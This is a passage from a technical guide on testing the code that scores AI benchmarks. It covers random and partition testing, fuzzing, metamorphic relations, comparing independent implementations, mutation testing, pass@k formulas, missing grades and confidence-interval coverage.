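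These figures change if the inputs depend on each other. Two conditions that each hold in 1% of draws may occur together in anywhere from 0% to 1% of draws. In Emmett and Goldman's project model, sales growth and cost growth were, realistically, positively correlated. But suppose a formula fails only when cost growth is in its top tenth and sales growth is in its bottom tenth. Independent draws produce this combination 1% of the time. If both growth rates follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.8, fewer than one draw in 30,000 produces it. A tester can use realistic correlations in some trials and independent draws in others.

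Some inputs should not be drawn independently. For example, a solution to a coding task cannot pass more hidden tests than the harness ran. If a program draws the two counts separately from the same range, it produces this impossible case in almost half the trials, and any strange score that results is a false alarm. The program should first draw the number of tests run, then draw the number passed from zero up to that number.

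Other faults appear only when two inputs are equal. For example, code that ranks models may mishandle ties. If the test program draws two scores independently from the 201 possible totals on a 200-task benchmark, they tie in about 0.5% of trials. Copying the first score into the second in a tenth of the trials raises the tie rate to more than 10%.

### Random draws or planned groups

Instead of drawing from the whole range, a tester can divide the inputs into groups and test some from each, which software researchers call partition testing. For the pencil grader, the groups might be whole numbers, decimals, negative numbers and empty answers. Researchers have argued since the 1980s about how much difference this makes, even though it seems obvious that a planned selection should work better than blind sampling.

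Simulations by Duran and Ntafos (1984), in *An Evaluation of Random Testing*, suggest that random testing often finds failures with less effort than planned testing, which divides the inputs into groups and tests each group. Hamlet and Taylor describe the setup as 25 or 50 groups with one test each. A group had a 2% chance of failing on nearly every input and otherwise failed on fewer than 5% of them. With 25 groups, 32 random tests found a failure as often as 25 planned ones, so random testing is more efficient if a planned test takes over 28% more effort than a random one, including the time spent designing the groups. Böhme and Paul, in *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing*, build their theory around this difference in effort, since every systematic method requires some analysis of the program and random testing requires none.

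Hamlet and Taylor expected planned testing to do better and repeated the simulations with other settings, but random testing was always at least 80% as effective. They also found a weakness in the model. Its programs failed on about 4% of inputs, far more than finished software should, and a group's failure rate had no link to how often random tests sampled it. When they made the failure-prone groups harder to hit at random, planned testing's advantage grew. In one setting, planned tests found a failure 71% of the time and random tests 48%. They concluded that dividing up the inputs helps only if it directs more tests to places where failures are likely, such as code written by the least experienced programmer or changed late in the project.

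Later theoretical work is more favourable to partition testing. If the number of tests in each group is proportional to the group's size, partition testing is at least as likely as random testing to find a fault. Suppose a fault affects 20% of the inputs in one half of the range and none in the other. Two random draws find it with probability 1 − 0.9², or 19%, while one draw from each half finds it 20% of the time. Partition testing can do worse if the allocation isn't proportional. If one group holds 90% of the inputs and the fault affects a tenth of that group, two random draws find it 17% of the time, while one draw from each group finds it only 10% of the time. *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (1998) also defends partition testing, arguing that some of the earlier conclusions against it were incorrect.

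The gain from proportional sampling can be small, as in the first example, or large. In *PSALM*, Zhou, Poon and colleagues (2025) extended the proof to metamorphic testing, which checks how the output changes when the input changes in a known way. They tried the method on eight programs with 184 planted faults. On a short program that calculates income tax, proportional selection of the starting inputs detected a planted fault 26% of the time on average, against 8% for random selection. On a program that checks whether two dates fall on the same day, the figures were 28% and 6%. On four other programs, the difference was less than two percentage points. Random selection was slightly ahead on one of these four, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to rounding the proportions to whole numbers of tests.

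Evidence from ordinary software projects is more limited. *Random Testing versus Partition Testing* (2011), a master's thesis, compared the two methods on one open-source program, Buddi. Partition testing reached more of the code, but the difference in faults found was not statistically significant, and one program is too few to settle which method works better.

To test scoring code, a tester can choose a group of inputs at random and then draw an input from that group. Suppose 1% of real answers to the pencil problem have decimal zeros. Sampling real answers would take about 300 draws to reach a 95% chance of exposing the "4.00" fault. If the program instead chooses with equal probability among four number styles, including decimal zeros, it takes 11 draws. The tester deliberately departs from proportional sampling here because they suspect that number formats cause scoring errors.

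### Letting the code guide the search

Fuzzing means running a program on a large number of generated inputs, usually to make it crash or to find security holes. A common variant, called coverage-guided or graybox fuzzing, tracks which parts of the code each input reaches and uses this to guide the search. Baez, Frias and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory*, describe it as an evolutionary search. The fuzzer starts with a few example inputs, makes a small random change to one of them and runs the program. If the changed input reaches new code, the fuzzer keeps it as a starting point for further changes; if not, the fuzzer usually discards it.

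Keeping inputs that reach new code can greatly reduce the number of attempts a fuzzer needs when the code checks something in stages. Imagine a parser with a fault that appears only after it has read the word "ANSWER", which it checks one letter at a time. A random string of six capital letters has about a 1 in 309 million chance of matching. A fuzzer that changes one random letter at a time has a 1 in 156 chance of getting the next letter right. Each correct letter takes the parser one step further, so the fuzzer keeps that string. If it always continues from its latest success, it needs at most about 940 changes on average to complete the word. But if the code compares the whole word in a single operation, a partly correct word reaches no new code, and the advantage disappears.

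For the same reason, coverage guidance would not help much with the "4.00" fault. The pencil grader compares two strings in a single line and either passes or fails the answer. Once the fuzzer has tried "4" and "5", it has covered both branches. "4.00" takes the same branch as "5", so the fuzzer would not keep it. The fault is missing code, which no input can reach. Hamlet and Taylor consider groups based on a program's specification particularly good at revealing missing logic.

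The 3/n limit doesn't apply to a guided search either, because each input depends on earlier results. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) points out that the chance of finding a particular error rises as the search goes on. One solution is to repeat the whole search from the beginning. *Robustness-Aware Evaluation and Enhancement of Mutation-Based Fuzzing for Bug Discovery* (2026) treats each complete run of the fuzzer as a single observation. Thirty independent runs without a failure would limit the chance of finding one in another run of the same length to about 10%, even if each run tried a million inputs.

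Testers can also estimate how much behaviour their tests have yet to reach. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, compares testing to counting species in a rainforest, where many species seen only once suggest that many more remain unseen. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) recommends the Good–Turing estimator, which divides the number of behaviours seen exactly once by the number of inputs. If 12 of 10,000 random inputs each took a path through the code that no other input took, the estimated chance that the next input takes a new path is 0.12%. If no errors have appeared so far, and any error would count as a new behaviour, this is also an estimated upper limit on the chance that the next input exposes an error. The 3/n limit is lower here, at 0.03%, but the tester can see from the path count that the inputs are still reaching new code.

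The estimate of remaining risk depends on what the tester counts. *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) distinguishes the chance that an input reaches any new code from the expected number of new pieces of code per input. If one rare input runs ten blocks that no other input reaches, counting blocks instead of paths records ten singletons for one event and makes the remaining risk look larger than it is.

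### Inputs that are not numbers

Most scoring code reads text, so a tester cannot simply widen a numerical range. Testers commonly generate text and other structured inputs in three ways, each with its own equivalent of a range's width and a distribution's tail.

| Method | How it makes an input | A wider distribution | The tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Builds it from parts according to rules | Gives rare rules and deep nesting more weight | Long, deeply nested or oddly formatted inputs |
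| Resampling | Draws from recorded values | Uses records from more models and tasks | The rarest recorded forms |
| Small edits | Changes a valid example | Makes more or larger edits | Inputs many edits away from any example |

A grammar for numerical answers might generate an optional sign, some digits, optional decimal zeros and an optional unit. A grammar for formulas can be recursive, defining an expression as either a number or the sum of two smaller expressions. The probability of choosing a sum then controls the size of the formulas. When it is 20%, about one formula in 22,500 has ten or more levels of nested sums, compared with one in 37 when it is 40%. This setting therefore strongly affects the chance of finding a fault that appears only in deeply nested formulas. Grammars produce valid inputs by design, but only the kinds their author thought of.

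Resampling avoids this by using values that actually occurred. *CheckCell* (Barowy, Gochev and Berger, 2014) uses it to look for wrong data in spreadsheets. Given a range of cells that feeds a formula, the tool draws about 2,800 new sets of values from that range with replacement and recalculates the formula for each set. Any given value is missing from roughly 37% of the new sets, so the tool can compare the original result with about 1,000 results obtained without that value. If the original result lies outside the middle 95% of these, the tool flags the value. For formulas that return text, it flags the value if the original result is rare among the others.

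In one example, somebody typed an exam grade of 87 as 78, which changed the student's result from a pass to a fail. A standard outlier test misses this error because 78 is an ordinary grade, but CheckCell flags it because it changes the result. In an experiment with planted typing errors, CheckCell found 12% of the errors and 8% of its warnings were correct, compared with 16% and 6% for an outlier test. Most of the planted errors barely affected any result. For errors that caused large changes in the spreadsheet's results, 20% of CheckCell's warnings were correct, compared with 4% for the outlier test.

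The tool also flagged a value in Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff's spreadsheet on public debt and economic growth. Norway had spent a single year in one of the debt categories, with growth of 10.2%. The number was right, but the spreadsheet gave that year the same weight in the category's average as Canada's 23 years. Resampling data can therefore reveal a questionable averaging rule as well as a typing error. Benchmarks that average over groups of very different sizes could have the same weighting problem.

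For a grader, the recorded values would be real model answers. Drawing 10,000 times from 200 recorded answers produces at most 200 different inputs. If none of them fails, the 3/n limit on the failure rate for similar answers from the same models is about 3/200, or 1.5%, and further draws from the same records do not lower it. Resampling whole answers also cannot produce a format missing from the records, such as one that only a future model will use.

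The program can produce some of these unrecorded forms by making small edits to a valid answer, such as changing a character, adding a space or appending ".00". To make their planted errors realistic, Barowy and colleagues paid 946 people to retype about 169,000 pieces of text shown as images. About 5% of the retyped pieces contained a mistake, and the researchers used these to build a generator of typical typing errors. A tester could study differences between models' answer formats in the same way.

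Some faults appear only when an example is edited in more than one way. Suppose there are ten equally likely kinds of edit and a fault needs two particular ones, such as a minus sign and a comma. A program that makes one edit per example will never find the fault, while one that makes two independent edits has a 2% chance of finding it with each example. More edits also make it harder to know the correct verdict. Adding ".00" to "87" leaves the answer correct, but swapping its digits makes it wrong, so the program has to record which edits change the meaning.

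With any of these methods, the tester can also define the tail by the code's output. Baez and colleagues study a fuzzer that looks for pairs of similar inputs that a program treats as differently as possible. For a grader that gives partial credit, such a pair could be two ways of writing the same answer that receive very different scores. These extremes are hard to predict from a short test. In a test on password-checking code, the largest difference in the first 3,226 runs was 69 program instructions. From the 13 largest differences, Baez and colleagues predicted a maximum of 73 for the next 20,000 runs, with a likely range of 48 to 99, and the actual maximum was 96.

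## Recognising a wrong output when the right one is unknown

A test on 10,000 random inputs produces 10,000 outputs, and the tester has to decide which are wrong. Panko's main objection to testing spreadsheets by running them is that testers lack an oracle, a way to tell whether an output is correct. A tester could write a mathematical model first and use it as the oracle, but Panko points out that people make errors in such models too, and that calculating one may itself require a spreadsheet. He concludes that without a strong oracle that is easy to apply, running test inputs makes no sense as a way of reducing errors.

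Wrong output from scoring code is hard to recognise because people run a benchmark to find out a score they don't know. In their survey of research on test oracles, Barr and colleagues quote a description of such programs as "written in order to determine the answer in the first place".

A tester can often recognise a wrong output without knowing the right one. A tax of −5, for example, is clearly impossible even if the tester hasn't worked out the correct tax. Such a check is called a partial oracle. It can show that some outputs are wrong, but an output that passes may still be wrong. The examples below are in Python, where `assert` stops the program if the condition after it is false.

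### Limits and conservation rules

The simplest partial oracle is a limit, such as the rule that accuracy lies between 0 and 1. A conservation rule requires the parts to add up to the whole:

```
correct, incorrect, ungraded = count(verdicts)
assert correct + incorrect + ungraded == number_of_tasks
```

Checking that the verdict counts add up to the number of tasks exposes a harness that loses a verdict or counts a task twice, but not one that puts a verdict in the wrong category. When the pencil grader rejects 20 correct answers because of their decimal zeros, the three counts still add up to 200.

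Limits expose a fault only when it pushes an output outside them. Suppose the harness repeats some tasks after a network failure, and a bug counts 5% of the successes twice but still divides by the original 200 tasks. A model that solves 80% of the tasks then scores 84%, which looks normal. The score exceeds 100% only if the model solves more than about 95% of the tasks. If the tester draws the simulated success rate evenly from 0 to 100%, about one trial in 20 breaks the limit, whereas every trial with a double-counted success breaks the conservation rule.

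Rules can also come from a tool such as Daikon, which Barr and colleagues describe. It records values while a program runs and lists the rules that held in every run. If the program is faulty, some of those rules can be wrong. From the faulty tax sheet, with sales between 0 and 300, such a tool might infer that tax is never below −25. People therefore have to sort the correct rules from the incorrect ones, and they often make mistakes. In one study that Barr and colleagues cite, people misclassified half of the incorrect rules that Daikon had inferred from a set of Java programs.

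### Metamorphic relations

Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) observed in *Metamorphic Testing* that testers usually do nothing further with a test that passes. They proposed assuming that the program still contains an error and using each passed test to build new ones.

One example in the paper is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. Checking that no shorter route exists is difficult in a large network. But if every link runs both ways, the distance from A to B must equal the distance from B to A. Any point on the shortest route must also divide it into two shortest routes, so the program's distances for the two parts should add up to the total. The faulty program in the example overwrote a stored distance with the latest one instead of keeping the smaller. It returned a plausible distance of 34 for one route, and asking for the same route in reverse exposed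 the error.

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, a survey of 93 studies, divide the method into four steps:

1. Choose one or more source inputs, for example at random.
2. Change them according to the relation to make follow-up inputs.
3. Run the program on all of them.
4. Check whether the outputs satisfy the relation.

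The relation must be a necessary property, meaning that every correct program satisfies it. If f is the function that averages verdicts and x₂ contains the verdicts of x₁ in a different order, then f(x₁) = f(x₂). In code:

```
shuffled = random.sample(verdicts, len(verdicts))
assert isclose(mean_score(shuffled), mean_score(verdicts))
```

`isclose` ignores the tiny rounding differences that can arise because computers add decimals with limited precision. Suppose a bug makes the scoring code leave out the last verdict. If 160 of the 200 verdicts are correct and their order is random, one shuffle has a 32% chance of putting the opposite verdict last and exposing the bug. Eight independent trials raise the chance to 95%.

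Wrong code can also satisfy a relation. If the code adds up all 200 verdicts but divides by 199, shuffling the verdicts doesn't change the result. A grader that marks every answer incorrect passes any test that requires the verdict to stay the same, including one that replaces "4" with "4.00". The tester therefore needs relations that require the output to change. For example, changing one incorrect verdict to correct must raise the mean by exactly 1/200, and the code that divides by 199 fails this test.

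Correct programs do not always satisfy a relation. This is common when the inputs are ordinary language. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, a program that labels film reviews as positive or negative should give the same label if "good" becomes "excellent". Other changes of wording can alter the meaning slightly, and then a different output may be right. *LLMORPH* (2026) describes more than 561,000 tests of three language models using such relations. The researchers checked 937 violations by hand and found that 0% to 70% were false alarms, depending on the relation and the task. Relations for language models that act as judges have the same problem.

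Finding good relations takes time and knowledge of the subject. Barr and colleagues considered automating this search the biggest challenge in metamorphic testing. According to Zheng and colleagues, researchers now use language models to propose relations from documentation and source code, but a person or another program still has to check that they are valid.

### A second implementation

Another way to get an oracle is to write the same function twice and compare the results. Barr and colleagues call the second version a pseudo-oracle.

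```
first, second = grade(answer, key), other_grade(answer, key)
assert first == second
```

If one grader compares text and another compares numbers, they will give different scores to "4.00" when the expected answer is "4". The difference does not show which grader is wrong. Two graders can also give the same score and both be wrong, because two programmers can misread the instructions in the same way.

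John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in 1986. They had 27 programmers at two universities write the same program, which decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of programmers in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 versions, of which 48 passed 200 random screening tests. They ran these 48 on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with a reference program's.

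Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent. Most of the faulty versions had trouble with the same piece of geometry. The program had to find the smallest circle that contains three points, but many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is far too large when the points lie almost in a line. There were 158 pairs of faulty versions from different agent systems, and in 87 of them both versions failed on exactly the same inputs, so comparing their outputs could easily reveal nothing.

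The experiment also shows how random testing can miss a shared fault. Ron and colleagues simulated majority votes among every possible group of three versions, and the worst groups failed on 419 of the million inputs. A fault with that failure rate has only an 8% chance of causing a failure in 200 random tests.

Comparison is still worth the effort. Twenty-seven of the 48 versions never failed, and comparing any of them with a faulty version on the same million inputs would have exposed all of the faulty version's failures. If a language model wrote the first grader, a different model should write the second. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, studied programs that 12 language models wrote for 224 problems. With five versions, majority voting achieved 44% of the improvement in reliability that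 independent failures would have allowed, but less than 30% when the same model wrote all five. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the prompt.

Some disagreements come from an unclear rule. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, the instructions did not make clear which of two equivalent angles to compare with a threshold. The two comparisons give the same result in exact arithmetic, but the specified tolerance for rounding errors made them differ close to the threshold. Scoring rules can be unclear in a similar way. Suppose a benchmark accepts answers within 1% and the key is 100. An answer of 101.005 is off by 1.005% of the key but 0.995% of the answer. Reasonable graders could disagree on whether to accept it, so the rule needs to specify which number the percentage refers to.

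### Round trips and simulated data

A round trip converts a value into another form and back. The tester knows the right result because it is the original value.

```
text = write_answer(number)
assert read_answer(text) == number
```

A round-trip test writes a value, reads it back and checks that it hasn't changed. With random numbers up to a million, this exposes a parser that stops at commas, provided that `write_answer` uses commas. It misses errors that cancel out. If one function saves costs at 100 times their true value and the other divides by 100 when it reads them, the test passes even though the saved file contains the wrong costs. A test that starts from text and requires identical text back can also raise a false alarm, because a correct program might turn "4.00" into "4".

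The tester can also simulate data from a known value and check whether the code recovers it:

```
verdicts = [random.random() < 0.7 for _ in range(100_000)]
assert abs(mean_score(verdicts) - 0.7) < 0.01
```

The first line creates 100,000 attempts that each have a 70% chance of success. The share of successes varies by chance around 70%, with a standard deviation of about 0.14 percentage points, so correct code almost never fails a test that allows a difference of one percentage point. With only 200 simulated attempts, correct code would fail the same test about four times in five. The tolerance therefore has to suit the amount of data. Barr and colleagues describe a form of metamorphic testing that uses statistical tests for this purpose.

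The test will usually miss a fault that shifts the score by less than the tolerance, or one that depends on something the simulation leaves out. In this example, every attempt has a verdict, so the test doesn't check how the code handles missing verdicts.

### Planting faults to test the checks

Faulty code can pass all of these checks, and mutation testing estimates how often this happens. A program makes many copies of the code, each with one small change, and runs the checks on every copy. In scoring code, it might replace "greater than" with "at least", divide by one task too few, or delete the line that removes spaces from an answer. The mutation score is the share of these planted faults that the checks catch. *Improving The Effectiveness of Automatically Generated Test Suites Using Metamorphic Testing* (2020) uses this score to measure how much metamorphic tests add to existing tests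 of numerical programs.

Imitating faults by making small changes to correct code makes sense only if real faults are small too. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980) assumed in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* that a competent programmer had written the program and that it was therefore nearly correct. But a programmer who misunderstands the scoring rule can write code quite different from the correct version, and single changes may not represent that mistake well.

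Some planted changes don't affect the code's output. Suppose the code finds the highest score in a list by replacing the current best whenever it reaches a greater score. If a planted change makes it replace equal scores too, it swaps a number for the same number, and no test of the output can detect the change. The tester should remove such changes before calculating the mutation score. If the checks catch 60 of 100 planted changes and 15 of the others don't affect the output, the mutation score is 60 out of 85, or 71%.

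No procedure can decide in every case whether two programs are equivalent, but the tester can run the original code and each changed copy on the same 10,000 random inputs. Any difference in the results proves that the change affects the output, and someone can then read the few copies whose results never differed. Without this step, a tester may be tempted to label every uncaught fault harmless, which would raise the mutation score to 100%.

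The mutation score also depends on which faults the tester plants. Suppose 90 of 100 planted faults give impossible outputs and the other ten shift the score by a few points. A check that outputs stay within their limits catches the 90 but misses the ten. Developers usually notice impossible outputs and fix them, so the faults left in finished scoring code are more likely to be small shifts, and a mutation score of 90% greatly overstates how many of them the check would catch. PACBOARD's perfect result on eight planted errors has this weakness. The tester can reduce the problem by measuring how often each planted fault causes a failure and how much it changes the score, then reporting separately on faults that rarely cause failures or have small effects.

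### A study of machine-written optimisation models

*Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (Li and Hai, 2026) combines metamorphic relations with planted faults. An optimisation model is a set of formulas that a program called a solver uses to find the best plan, such as the cheapest mix of vans and trucks for a delivery. Language models can write these formulas from a description in words, but the result often runs without errors and solves the wrong problem.

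Li and Hai's tests do not need the right answer. They use the role that the description gives to each number, such as a budget, a cost or a minimum requirement. The tests include the following:

- Raising a budget must not make the best result worse.
- Cutting an essential capacity to zero must leave no possible plan.
- Making an activity extremely expensive must give the same result as banning it.
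- Swapping all the numbers of two interchangeable products must leave the result unchanged.

In one example, raising a budget from 200 to 401 worsened the result from 3,540 to 3,890. This proved that the model was wrong and suggested that the error involved the budget.

Li and Hai proved that a correct model passes all of their tests, and the tests flagged none of 326 correct models. They also tried an earlier method, which changes a number drastically and flags the model if the result moves by less than 5%. It flagged 54.9% of the same models. A correct model can fail this check when the change doesn't affect the result. For example, if a company has far more trucks than it needs, having fewer may not affect the best plan.

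The researchers then planted 6,947 faults of 11 kinds. The table shows how many the tests caught with access to a full description of the correct model's structure.

| Planted fault | Caught |
|---|---|
| Maximising instead of minimising, or the reverse | 100% |
| "At most" and "at least" exchanged | 73.3% |
| A limit or requirement typed in as a fixed number | 60.8% |
| One cost or profit missing from the total | 44.2% |
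| A limit or requirement missing | 42.9% |
| The numbers of two limits exchanged | 41.4% |
| Another number from the description typed in as a fixed number | 38.8% |
| One number multiplied by ten | 38.8% |
| The rates of two products exchanged | 27.1% |
| The whole objective doubled | 0% |
| A redundant limit added | 0% |

A study that planted only the most obvious fault, the reversed goal, would have reported perfect detection.

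Li and Hai predicted the two zeros. They proved that their tests cannot detect when an objective has been multiplied by a positive constant, because the multiplication does not change how any two results compare. This fault is harmless in their setting because the best plan stays the same. Doubling every benchmark score would also preserve the ranking, but the published numbers would be wrong. A benchmark author can detect this fault by checking that a list of correct verdicts scores exactly 1.

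The tests also cannot detect an extra limit that never affects a result during testing. Similarly, if a grader wrongly rejects answers above 5,000, no relation can expose the error unless some inputs exceed 5,000.

A third proof concerns a number that is always wrong by the same factor, as when a model treats hours as minutes. Changing that number alone does not expose the fault, because a larger value still moves the result in the right direction and zero multiplied by any factor is still zero. Only the swap test can reliably catch it, and only when the description contains two interchangeable products. The same fault could occur in code that adds up the cost of using two AI models. If the code multiplies the first model's price by ten, using more text still costs more and using none still costs nothing. Swapping the two models' prices and usage should leave the total unchanged, but with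 this fault the total usually changes.

To compare their tests with other methods, Li and Hai used a smaller set of 132 planted faults and 60 correct models. Their tests caught 63 of the faults, or 47.7%. Without the 24 doubled objectives and redundant limits, the figure was 58.3%. A language model that reviewed each model five times and took a majority vote caught 93.2% of all 132 faults, but it also rejected 11.7% of the correct models.

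The tests were weaker when they relied on the faulty model's own formulas instead of a description of the correct structure. Overall detection fell from 44.5% to 29.2%, and detection of missing limits fell to zero because a limit missing from the model is also missing from the tests. Canedo's air traffic control tests had a similar weakness, since some took their expected value from the faulty code.

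The guarantee against false alarms also depends on reading the description correctly. In another experiment, a language model identified the role of each number and then wrote the optimisation model. The tests flagged 155 of 562 optimisation models whose results matched the benchmark's answers. Li and Hai found real defects in 23.2% of the flagged models and traced the rest to mistakes in identifying the roles.

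A comparison with the benchmark's answer would have passed the models with real defects. It would also have missed 1,321 of the planted faults, because they left the best result for the original numbers unchanged. These were 23.8% of the planted faults, excluding the kinds that the theory predicted would be hard or impossible to detect. Li and Hai's tests caught 40.4% of the 1,321.

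## Testing averages, rankings and cost totals with simulated results

The aggregator is much like Emmett and Goldman's project model, but its inputs are counts of passes, partial-credit scores, token prices and running times. The spreadsheet method therefore works on it with almost no changes. A tester runs the aggregator on thousands of invented results files, which costs almost nothing because it needs no calls to an AI model.

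A benchmark score is usually an estimate of an underlying rate, such as the chance that a model solves a task. Some faults in the scoring code produce only plausible scores, and the easiest way to find them is to simulate attempts from a known rate and check whether the code's estimate is close to that rate.

### Results to invent and rules to check

| Invented input | Property to check |
|---|---|
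| A task with no attempts | The code reports it as unscored, not as 0 or 1 |
| All passes or all failures | The score is exactly 1 or 0 |
| Missing grades | Passes, failures and missing grades add up to the number of attempts |
| The same record twice | The copy changes neither the score nor the cost |
| Tied models | Reordering the rows of the file does not change anyone's rank |
| Unequal task weights | Doubling every weight changes nothing, and a weight of zero has the same effect as deleting the task |
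| Random prices and token counts | The total equals the sum of the simulated charges |

Unequal weights matter because some faults don't affect the score when all weights are 1. For example, code that divides by the number of tasks instead of the sum of the weights passes every test where all weights are 1. Doubling the weights exposes the error because the score doubles when it should stay the same.

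Duplicates often come from reruns. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, often has to restart runs because the infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing. Suppose a model passes 140 of 200 tasks, or 70%, and somebody reruns the 60 failures and appends the new results to the same file. If 15 of the reruns pass, code that counts every row reports 155 passes in 260 rows, or 59.6%. Code that keeps only the latest row for each task reports 77.5%, because the model got a second chance at every task it failed. Both scores are plausible, so the problem is hard to notice from the score alone.

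The tester has to compare the cost total with the known sum of the simulated charges. If three calls cost 2, 3 and 5 cents and the log also contains a subtotal of 10, code that adds up the whole column reports 20 cents instead of 10. Doubling all the prices would not reveal this error, because the wrong total doubles too. Liu found a doubled cost column, as well as ungraded episodes, on HAL, a public leaderboard for agents.

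### The chance that one of several attempts succeeds

Coding benchmarks often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. To estimate it, the harness makes n attempts, where n is at least k, and counts the c that succeed. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) gives an unbiased formula, meaning one that is right on average:

1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

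C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the share of possible groups of k attempts that contain only failures. A programmer might instead use the observed success rate, c/n, to calculate 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, but this formula consistently underestimates pass@k.

With five attempts and k = 2, the formulas give these results:

| Successes out of 5 | Unbiased | Naive |
|---|---|---|
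| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 |

Both formulas will pass tests that cover only the obvious cases, no successes and five successes. They will also pass tests that check whether the result stays between 0 and 1 and never falls as the number of successes rises.

Simulation from a known rate does expose the bias. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.2, the true pass@2 is 1 − 0.8², or 0.36. Over many simulated tasks, the unbiased formula averages 0.36 and the naive one 0.328. A short test is enough:

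```
counts = [sum(random.random() < 0.2 for _ in range(5))
          for _ in range(10_000)]
average = mean(pass_at_k(5, c, 2) for c in counts)
assert abs(average - 0.36) < 0.01
```

With 10,000 simulated tasks, the unbiased formula fails this test by chance less than once in 1,000 runs, while the naive formula almost always fails. With only 200 tasks, chance variation would often hide the difference.

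For k = 2, the naive formula falls short by p(1 − p)/n on average, where p is the true success rate and n is the number of attempts. If p is 0.2 or 0.8, the shortfall is 0.032 with five attempts and 0.0016 with 100. If a developer runs one model five times per task and another 100 times, the naive formula therefore scores the second model higher on average, even when both are equally good.

Random values of n and k can reveal a different problem. *HLS-Eval* (2025), a benchmark for hardware design, prints a common short implementation of the unbiased formula that returns 1 whenever n − c is less than k. This is correct when n is at least k, because any group of k attempts must then include a success. But suppose one of the five attempts planned for pass@5 is lost to a crash and the other four fail. Then n − c is 4, which is less than 5, so the function gives the task a perfect score. It does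 the same for a task with no attempts. *HLS-Eval* notes that n is normally at least k, but a tester who draws only such values will miss this fault.

A correct formula can also receive the wrong counts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises evaluations that use the number of test cases in one submission as n, when n should be the number of independent attempts. Suppose every program a model writes passes eight of ten hidden tests. No program is correct, so the true pass@5 is 0, but counting tests instead of attempts gives n = 10, c = 8 and a pass@5 of 1. Simulating values of c would miss this mistake, so the tester has to simulate the results of individual hidden tests and run all the code that turns them into a score.

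The pass@k formula also assumes that attempts are independent. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) describes a search method that produces related attempts in one run, and acknowledges that this may slightly bias the pass@k estimate. In an extreme case, all five attempts in a run share one plan and succeed or fail together, with a 20% chance of success. The pass@2 estimate then averages 20%, which is correct for two attempts from the same run, but two attempts from separate runs would succeed at least once 36% of the time. The benchmark's designers have to specify which of these probabilities the score should estimate before anyone can test the code.

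### Attempts without a grade

Suppose a harness makes 100 attempts, the grader returns a verdict on 60, and 30 of those pass. Excel's AVERAGE function gives 50% if the harness leaves the other 40 cells blank, because the function skips blank cells, but 30% if the harness fills them with zeros.

The results file alone can't show which figure is closer to the truth. A simulation can produce this file, on average, in several ways:

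| How the grades go missing | True success rate |
|---|---|
| 40% of all attempts lose their grade | 50% |
| 25% of successes and 50% of failures lose it | 40% |
| 57% of failures and no successes lose it | 30% |
| 57% of successes and no failures lose it | 70% |

Skipping missing grades is right in the first row, and counting them as failures is right in the third. The last row could occur if successful attempts take longer and often reach a time limit before the grader runs. A tester who deletes grades only at random will conclude that skipping them is always safe. It is better to simulate several causes of missing grades, check that the code follows the benchmark's written rule in each case, and report how many grades are missing beside the score.

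Some scoring rules deliberately count an unreadable answer as wrong. Epoch AI, a research group, gives no points on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, if the answer doesn't follow the required format. It notes that models can therefore score below random guessing. A model that guesses among four options and formats 80% of its answers correctly would average 20%. A check that requires at least 25% would raise a false alarm, though the low score is still a good reason to read some of the answers.

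### Confidence intervals

Many benchmarks report an interval around each score to show how much the score might vary by chance. A method for 95% confidence intervals should produce intervals that contain the true value 95% of the time. The tester can check this by simulating many results files from a known success rate and calculating the share of intervals that contain that rate, which statisticians call the coverage.

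In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested the most common 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed accuracy. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1 and simulated 200 results files for each one at each of four benchmark sizes. With 100 questions, the intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time instead of 95%.

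The problem is worse at extreme scores. If a model answers all 20 questions correctly, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval, an alternative that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from about 84% to 100%. Looking at extreme outputs, as in the spreadsheet method, reveals this problem even when the model's true accuracy is unknown, because nobody should be certain of that accuracy after 20 questions.

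Coverage can be good on average but poor at some accuracies. With a true accuracy of 98% and 100 questions, about 13% of simulated runs contain no failures and so give an interval of zero width, which misses the true accuracy and leaves coverage at only about 87%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) therefore reports the worst coverage as well as the average when comparing methods for small benchmarks. The simulations support the Wilson interval for pass/fail scores and show that most bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed results, are too narrow below 100 items. Arawjo also tests the complete software package, because methods that work separately can fail when combined.

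The same simulation can catch programming errors. Suppose a harness makes eight attempts per task and the code treats them as eight separate tasks. If a model always succeeds or always fails on a given task, the intervals are too narrow by a factor of √8, and their coverage is about 51%. The tester has to give each simulated task its own success rate, because the error would not show up if all the attempts were independent.

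### Ratings from pairwise comparisons

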